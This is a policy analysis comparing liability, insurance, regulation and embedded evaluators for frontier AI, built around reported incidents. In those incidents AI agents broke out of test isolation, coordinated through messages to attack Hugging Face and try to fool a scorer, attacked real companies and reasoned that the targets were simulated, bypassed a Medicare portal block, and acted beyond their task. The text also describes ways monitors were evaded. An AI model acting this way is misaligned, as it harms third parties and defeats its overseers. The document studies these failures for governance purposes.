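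METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August, says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check.

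Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 parts of the live system that serves Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Isolation failed because all the sandboxes relied on a shared internal service for software packages, which had flaws that nobody knew about.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training runs had already used the same service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were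 on the internet again. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, 12 days after they had regained internet access.

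### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of their test environments to reach the internet.

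In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

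The first search missed a fourth incident. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about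 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The revised explanation matters for the choice of safeguards. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four breaches, as Anthropic says, but it would not change how the same model behaves when someone deliberately gives it internet access.

### Agents with permission to be online

On 18 June, OpenAI gave one of its agents the harmless task of researching public spending on medicine in Australia. The agent requested information from a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent found a way around the block, opened non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, wrote files onto an internal server. OpenAI says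 this happened during an internal evaluation.

The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Safeguards failed both at the portal, an old system with weak protection, and at OpenAI, where nothing stopped the agent from trying to get around a refusal.

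The Australian government heard about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the government's own systems had not detected it. OpenAI became aware of it in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. So nobody knew about the breach for at least the first 44 days, and OpenAI then knew for 10 to 40 days without telling the government. The agency that runs Medicare took another five days to report the breach to the national cyber security centre.

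The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident with Mythos 5. It deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without its cyber safeguards, expecting it to stay within its task, but the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident itself on 4 August. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model had not escaped its sandbox and the institute found no real-world harm.

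OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages between agents. An attack on that scale probably is an outlier. But the Medicare agent got past a barrier without having been asked to hack anything, which suggests that agents bypass barriers more often than OpenAI's description implies.

### Pauses, repairs and another gap

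OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It disabled ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, except for one copy that it found and stopped on 29 July. It ended all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July.

Broader pauses came in August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported on 18 August that after the attack the company had halted reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also suspended much of its work on Astra until it could move that work into more secure environments, moving safety and alignment research first. It admitted that it had not monitored every training run or every use of a model, because it had concentrated on the ones it considered riskiest.

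Many of the technical repairs concern isolation and monitoring, but OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must be involved, and who has the authority to stop the work. These rules address the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw the problem and let the run continue.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, it had restarted the evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them by hand. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each task is solvable, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for another way to finish it. It also asks them to have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision, before the real test begins.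 Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is no internet, which may be untrue.

OpenAI's repairs were not completely effective. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The harm seems to have been negligible. OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach quickly, but staff were much slower to shut the run down. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a pause on all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the separate discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

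### What each check could have done

| Check | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's test breaches | Medicare portal | UK institute's test | September training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | No, the main model was never for release | Too late, but might have exposed earlier breaches | Too late | No, this was a safety test | Too late |
| Training permit | Yes, if a breach of isolation had to stop the work | Only if it covered partners' tests | Only if it covered tests on the live internet | No | Unlikely, since restrictions were in place |
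| Stricter isolation | Yes, if it covered shared services | Yes | Only by keeping the agent off live websites | Only by changing the test | Yes |
| Live monitoring | Yes, if an alarm stopped the run | Yes, in later replays | Probably | Probably | Limited the breach |
| Embedded evaluator | Perhaps, with access to security alarms | Perhaps, with access to all test records | Could have shortened the delay | An outside evaluator ran the test | Little to add |
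| Liability | Incentive only | Weak, as victims had not noticed | Weak, as losses were small | None, as no harm was found | None |

Release approval does badly at stopping these incidents because all the harm happened before the release decision or outside its scope. GPT-5.6, for example, was released to the public on 9 July after CAISI tested it. Within days, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers were considering a product, but the attack involved a test version. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A reviewer could therefore have been right to approve the public version and still have learned very little about the danger inside the company.

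A release review could still have helped indirectly if it had included the records of earlier tests. The January breach involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so the evidence was in Anthropic's files before the finished model came out. A reviewer who found it could have had the open connection closed before the breaches that began in April. But finding it would have taken a very good reviewer, because Anthropic's own first search missed the breach even though its staff knew what they were looking for.

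A training permit would apply at a better time. OpenAI found that its research model became more likely during training to probe systems it was not supposed to touch, because the training sometimes rewarded this. But an authority reviewing OpenAI's plans beforehand would have read that the sandboxes had no direct internet access, and would probably have been satisfied. The useful part of a permit would have been a requirement to stop and report whenever an agent got past its isolation. That requirement would have applied on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. However, Congress could impose the same duty on every frontier developer without requiring permits, so this is a better argument for the duty than for the permit. In Anthropic's case, the permit would also have had to cover tests that another company was running.

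Stricter isolation addresses the fault most directly, but both companies had believed their isolation was adequate, so a rule that simply required "adequate isolation" would have changed nothing unless someone also tested it. Testing Anthropic's isolation would have been easy, because a tester only had to check before each run whether the machine could reach the internet. Testing OpenAI's would have been harder because the shared service had flaws that no checklist could have included. The best protection against unknown flaws is a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first, which OpenAI has since added. Isolation doesn't suit an agent that needs current information from live websites. A company could give such an agent saved copies of pages instead, which would have protected the Medicare portal but would make the agent less useful.

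Live monitoring has the most encouraging evidence, but an alarm alone may not stop a run. On 27 June, OpenAI's investigators had an alarm and understood roughly where it came from, but the run continued. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring work to stop after an unexplained breach. After it adopted a stricter rule and wider monitoring, the time from an agent's escape to an alarm fell from 11 days in July to 15 minutes in September. The two incidents were different, so the improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest, but it is large enough to take seriously.

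In Anthropic's replays, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents. But another set of monitors, which examine the reasoning in transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 breach. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that conclusion as correct. This is worrying because a model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead its monitor. A monitor that looks mainly at actions would be harder to mislead, because it would detect that a software package had gone to a real public registry regardless of the model's reasoning.

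An embedded evaluator might have questioned the decision of 27 June, but only with access to security alarms and the freedom to take a concern to the top of the company. METR had much less access and freedom when two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it left out nothing important without saying so. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scope was too narrow and that the investigators could not question the main model. They also pointed out that METR had to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6, which had taken part in the attack. One commenter noted in reply that OpenAI twice invited the team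 back when its data turned out to be incomplete.

The better evidence for outside evaluators comes from Anthropic, which found the January breach while preparing records for METR. METR had not yet examined the records, but Anthropic looked again because it had to hand over a complete set. In the Medicare case, an evaluator could have pressed OpenAI to notify Australia as soon as the company knew, up to 40 days earlier than it did.

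Liability would probably have given the companies only a weak incentive to prevent these incidents. Two of Anthropic's victims learned about the break-ins only because Anthropic told them, and an Australian minister described the effects of the Medicare breach as relatively minor. Liability alone could also discourage a company from searching its old transcripts, since any breach it finds might lead to a claim. A duty to search for breaches and notify the victims would reduce that problem.

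The incidents are stronger evidence for better internal safeguards than for government pre-approval, but they are much weaker evidence for leaving those safeguards to the companies. OpenAI ignored its own alarms, Anthropic relied on a setting that nobody had checked, and both companies learned of their agents' worst behaviour only after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The most useful law would probably require companies to have their isolation tested independently, stop work after a breach and tell the people affected within days.

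### What the disclosed incidents leave out

This section covers only incidents that companies and institutes found and chose to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Every case here comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because they went back through their records and published what they found. Other developers may have disclosed no incidents because their safeguards are better or because they haven't looked for any.

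The rate of six breaches in 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, can also be falsely reassuring. The total left out the transcripts containing the January breach, and the rate depends heavily on how many of the runs had an open connection and a task that sent the model looking for another target. It is a poor guide to how often a future model would do the same thing, especially if a company runs many more tests.

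Prevented incidents leave no record. If a firewall stopped an agent, or a worried reviewer persuaded a company to postpone a test, nobody would count it as an incident. The record therefore shows internal safeguards mainly when they failed, not how often they worked. It is an equally unfair test of outside approval, which had no chance to prevent anything because no American law required it.

The damage was also limited, since no one died and the victims could replace stolen credentials and rebuild their servers. These cases don't show whether the same safeguards would work against a model that was trying to hide from its developer.

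These incidents are especially weak evidence against release approval. Its supporters worry a great deal about members of the public misusing a released model, for example to plan a biological attack, and none of the incidents involved such misuse. A release review might be very valuable against that danger even though it would have done almost nothing to protect Hugging Face.

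## Liability and insurance

Liability can make a developer careful even if nobody reviews its plans. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models do can use everything it knows about them to decide which precautions are worth the money. The government doesn't need a licensing agency or a definition of a safe model, because victims start the process by suing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with a proposed slowdown among AI laboratories, arguing that developers carry enormous liabilities if their models do real damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

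Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Suppose a developer's agent escapes during a test and wipes a hospital's records. Under negligence, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more, such as testing the isolation first, whereas under strict liability it would only have to show that the agent caused the loss. A court may also award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually for malicious or reckless conduct.

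According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Product liability, which is sometimes strict, might also apply, but state courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. It also applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so it would not cover risky internal use or the theft of a model's weights. Negligence can cover both, which is an advantage over release approval.

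Negligence law leaves a gap, though, because it requires people to take care against causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, who has no claim for negligence. Many cyberattacks cause the same sort of loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do nothing that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

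### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Journal of Legal Studies, 1984) is the standard comparison of lawsuits and safety rules. Shavell bases the comparison on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more about the risks than a regulator would. The developer of a frontier model usually does. But a government may know more about how terrorists would use the model, and neither side can yet measure the chance of losing control of it. The effect of liability also depends on what managers believe. If they believe the chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent when it is really 5 percent, they will spend too little on safety even if they would have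 to pay for all the damage.

A company also can't lose more than it has. The biggest developers could pay for most ordinary accidents, but *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million per death, the company would owe $1 trillion. A company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

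Some of those who cause harm are never sued because their victims don't notice the harm, as in some of Anthropic's test breaches, or can't tell who caused it. The victims of a biological attack might never find out which model the attackers used, especially if the attackers ran it on their own computers.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check everyone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter, makes this point especially about very unlikely events. Frontier AI is unusual because there are few developers to check and the unlikely events could be enormous. Leaving aside the companies' own costs, an agency costing $100 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

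Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave typical accidents to the courts but regulate serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By the same reasoning, courts could handle much of the harm that chatbots do to individual users. The catastrophic risks of frontier AI look more like the hazards he would regulate.

### When a worthwhile precaution does not pay

Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance that a model does $100 billion of harm from 5 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, saving society $4 billion, or $2 billion after paying for the precaution. A strictly liable firm that could pay the full $100 billion would make the same calculation and take the precaution.

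If the firm can pay only $40 billion, the precaution reduces its expected bill from $2 billion to $0.4 billion. The $1.6 billion saving is less than the precaution costs, so the firm declines. The precaution would be worth buying only if the firm had more than $50 billion at stake, or more than $100 billion if it also expected half of its victims' claims to fail.

The same firm has little reason to buy insurance. Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm that can't pay in full for the harm it causes has less reason to insure and also takes too little care. Without the precaution, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be $5 billion, while the firm's own expected loss is $2 billion, so most of the premium would protect other people.

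A law could require the firm to buy $20 billion of insurance cover on top of its own $40 billion. If the insurer set the premium according to the risk, the precaution would cut the premium from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. The firm's total saving would rise to $2.4 billion, and it would buy the precaution even though the victims of a disaster would still go partly unpaid. But if the insurer charged every firm the same premium for full cover, the precaution would save this firm nothing, and the insurance would be worse for safety than no insurance.

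Punitive damages for near misses, by contrast, could make the firm's savings from the precaution match society's. Suppose the weakness behind the disaster also causes small break-ins, which are four times as likely as the disaster with or without the precaution. The precaution then cuts the chance of a break-in from 20 percent to 4 percent. A disaster would leave $60 billion unpaid, so a court adds a quarter of that, $15 billion, to the damages for each break-in. With the precaution, the firm's expected punitive damages fall from $3 billion to $0.6 billion. This saves the firm $2.4 billion on top of the original $1.6 billion, for a total of $4 billion, the same amount society saves.

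| Arrangement | Firm's expected saving | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, firm can pay $100 billion | $4 billion | Yes |
| Liability, firm can pay $40 billion | $1.6 billion | No |
| The same, plus $20 billion of insurance priced by risk | $2.4 billion | Yes |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | None | No |
| Liability up to $40 billion, plus $15 billion for each near miss | $4 billion | Yes |
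| Direct safety rule, firm can pay $40 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes, because the law requires it |

A direct rule does not depend on how much the firm can pay, but the regulator has to estimate the costs and benefits roughly correctly. If the precaution really cut the risk only from 5 percent to 4 percent, the firm would have to spend $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Under liability, a firm that knew this could skip the precaution.

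Under negligence, the $40 billion firm faces a closer decision. If the firm were certain that a court would accept the precaution as reasonable care, buying it would cost $2 billion and save the same amount by removing all of the firm's liability. Any doubt about how the court would rule would favour refusing.

### Punitive damages, compulsory insurance and certification

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes the near-miss approach for AI. He argues that most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large to compensate, so courts should make companies pay for that risk in earlier cases where the damage is small enough to compensate. He would also make frontier developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who keep wild animals or blast with dynamite.

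The approach depends on near misses occurring. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary on the forum LessWrong, Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a kind of disaster that gives no smaller warnings. In the illustration, if near misses were only as common as disasters, the firm would have to pay $60 billion for each one, which it doesn't have. A commenter on LessWrong wanted a policy that would not discourage small early warnings. Huge awards for near misses would give companies a strong reason to hide them.

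A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, using the same immature science that makes licensing difficult. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. If a break-in did $10 million of damage, a $15 billion punitive award would be 1,500 times the compensation. Weil's idea would probably need legislation, and perhaps a more sympathetic court.

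Ramakrishnan objects mainly to strict liability, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model did but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a cyber-defence model saves other people $10 billion, helps criminals do $3 billion of damage and earns its developer $1 billion. The benefits far exceed the harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 billion by releasing the model. This is a good argument against strict liability for misuse, but it is less persuasive when a developer's own agents escape during a test, since the public loses very little if the developer doesn't run a badly isolated test.

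Weil would also require insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. An insurer with its own money at stake could inspect a laboratory, charge less for good isolation and turn away a reckless developer. If the law forbade operating without cover, the insurer's refusal would amount to a private veto. But insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes. One fault in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, so an insurer could not rely on most policyholders going a year without a claim.

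Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection is a sensible incentive for firms that worry about unpredictable juries. But certifiers would compete for developers' business, which might lead them to lower their standards. If a certifier made a mistake, the victims of misuse might have nobody to sue who could pay. The plan depends heavily on the government being willing to withdraw a lax certifier's authority.

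### What courts, prosecutors and insurers have done

Most of the private lawsuits have concerned chatbots' effects on their users. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought over her teenage son's suicide. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and four related ones, so no jury decided what reasonable care requires of a chatbot company.

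OpenAI has faced many more claims. Matt and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and seven more suits followed on one day that November. In December a bank sued it over the case of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

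Two of the claims show how hard it can be to hold the developer responsible. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In the other, James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, but Gates also has to connect the alleged plot to OpenAI.

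Families and survivors of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are also suing OpenAI. In October 2026, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November, 19 months after the shooting, OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

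State attorneys general have become more aggressive. By June 2026, a coalition of 42 was investigating OpenAI's user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

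California's case matters most for frontier safety because it concerns testing rather than a finished product. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which his office calls "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. The state doesn't have to prove negligence for these claims, which may help given the gap in liability for financial losses. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out for a problem at every major laboratory.

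OpenAI will also find it hard to blame its agents. Another California law, passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that they are not liable because an AI acted autonomously.

Some plaintiffs want courts to stop AI development. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI developing frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, the Russian trade site Sostav reports. Such an injunction would work like a veto, but the judge would be applying general law and would have no AI testing staff. Courts may well hesitate to take on that role.

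Insurers have been cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought American regulators' permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, however, began covering losses from faulty AI tools in 2025. Little cover was available to developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. In the earlier illustration, $300 million of well-priced cover would add only $12 million to the firm's financial incentive to take a $2 billion precaution.

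### Whether liability is enough

Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. He was responding to Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, who saw liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. The evidence since then favours their view on catastrophic risks, although Weil is right that liability can take effect before Congress agrees on legislation.

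Causation is hard to prove when a person misuses a model. The victim has to show that the model made a difference, and the developer can reply that the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere. That reply will often be true, as it apparently was for the Fable 5 bypass. If ten models would each have given the same help, every developer could make this argument, and the victims might recover nothing. Harm caused by an escaped agent is much easier to trace, since the developer's own records may show every command the agent ran. Liability is therefore likely to discourage careless testing more than it discourages the release of a dangerous model.

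But those records belong to the company that might have to pay. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which makes liability alone "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. Society relies on these developers to discover the risks. Changing the standard of liability won't remove this problem. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government or credibly neutral experts need the power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce their risks.

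He also suggests that if a model clearly malfunctioned, a court could let the jury infer carelessness from that fact alone. This would help victims who can show that a model malfunctioned but not why, and it would make it cheaper to bring a case over, for example, a chatbot that encouraged a child to commit suicide. It would not help with harms that nobody can trace or that no company could pay for.

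Courts are slow, too. California sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is fast for a lawsuit, but OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Nineteen months after the Florida State shooting, OpenAI and the plaintiffs were still arguing over whether the claims should go ahead. A slow judgment can still deter a company that expects it, but developers can't use it to decide what precautions to take now, and a manager who expects to have left before the verdict may care less about it.

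### Why rules and liability can work together

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) starts from this uncertainty about what courts will demand. It models a company that chooses a level of precaution, x. The precaution costs C(x), and the expected harm, A(x), falls as x rises. The socially best level of precaution minimises C(x) + A(x). Under a negligence rule, the company instead minimises C(x) + R(x)A(x), where R(x) is the chance that a court would find its precautions inadequate after an accident.

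Extra precaution helps a company by reducing harm and making a finding of negligence less likely. If the company has a fairly good idea of what courts require, a little more care greatly improves its chance of escaping liability, so it may take more care than is worthwhile. If it has almost no idea, a little more care hardly changes that chance, and it takes too little. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty, and frontier AI in 2026 is surely another.

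To see how a rule can help, suppose a firm thinks a court is equally likely to demand precaution level 1 or level 5. The firm then expects to pay for half of the harm at levels 1 to 4 and for none at level 5. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Level | Cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Firm's total, liability alone | Firm's total, with a minimum of level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
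| 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | Not allowed |
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose society does best at level 3 of care, but the firm chooses level 2. A regulator then makes level 2 the legal minimum. The firm no longer expects a court to accept level 1 as reasonable care, so it concludes that the court will demand level 5. Because it would have to pay for all the harm at any level below 5, it chooses level 3. The minimum works even though it is lower than the best level, because liability gives the firm a reason to exceed it.

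Kolstad and colleagues show that this holds more generally. When a rule and liability work together, the rule should usually be less strict than it would be on its own. This result rests on the strong assumptions that companies can pay for the harm, the regulator enforces the rule perfectly, and courts adjust their expectations to it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the proof needs one further, fairly mild assumption. If liability already makes companies too careful, adding a rule makes things worse. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It finds that using both tools is generally better than using either alone when companies may be unable to pay or may escape a lawsuit, and the regulator knows too little.

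For frontier AI, this means lawmakers can write rules before settling exactly how much safety is enough. They could require a few basic precautions, such as independent tests of isolation, and let the threat of lawsuits push companies further. But Kolstad and colleagues' argument for a modest rule fails when nobody could win a lawsuit. In their 1987 paper, they suggest relying on rules alone in such cases, including for harms so new that nobody understands their consequences but people suspect they would be catastrophic. A rule against helping with biological weapons would therefore have to be strict enough to work without lawsuits.

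Ball's proposal would deliberately remove some of the incentive that liability adds to regulation. Kolstad and colleagues assumed that a company could follow every rule and still lose a negligence case. Under Ball's plan, certification would protect a company from claims over its customers' misuse, so the company would have much less financial reason to do more than the certifier required. The certifier could then no longer rely on a modest minimum and would have to work out the right level of precaution itself.

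## Outside evaluators without a veto

The certifiers in Ball's plan could at least deny a developer legal protection. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its systems and staff, have no such power. They inspect and test models and safeguards and publish their findings, and the developer decides what to do about them. This arrangement falls between self-policing and pre-approval because the company keeps control of its launches, but the public no longer has to rely entirely on the company's account of its safety.

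Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested a model over an online connection shortly before its release. They could see how the model behaved, but not how the company used it internally or whether the company's monitors worked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first embedded assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents.

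That system monitored only the traffic it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator could disguise an agent's traffic and avoid monitoring by changing a single setting. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that Anthropic wasn't monitoring the helper agents that its agents launched, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. It took one person only three weeks to find these problems.

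### What an evaluator needs

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research group GovAI, list seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle in advance: what the evaluator may examine, how they may gather information, how long the assessment lasts, when it happens, what terms govern it, what the public learns, and who hears about a serious problem. They want evaluators to be present continuously, to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and to publish a detailed report at least every quarter.

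Access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, matters because the finished model may not show how its behaviour changed along the way. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that testing the final version will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming halfway through training and later omit them from what it writes, or learn to word them innocently. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, whose rate of remarking that it might be under test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the released model would not know about the rise and could not look for the training that caused it.

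Evaluators also need some of the training data to check whether the tasks reward cheating. Developers guard this data closely, but a random sample would reveal much less to a competitor than the full dataset would.

An evaluator with access to live monitors could measure the catch rates and false alarm rates that companies rarely publish, and check what staff do when an alarm goes off. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's account of its March pilot does not describe any test of how staff respond to alarms. That response failed at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

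In interviews, employees can explain things that nobody has written down, such as which safeguards they privately distrust. But they may also censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places where the evaluator can't see them.

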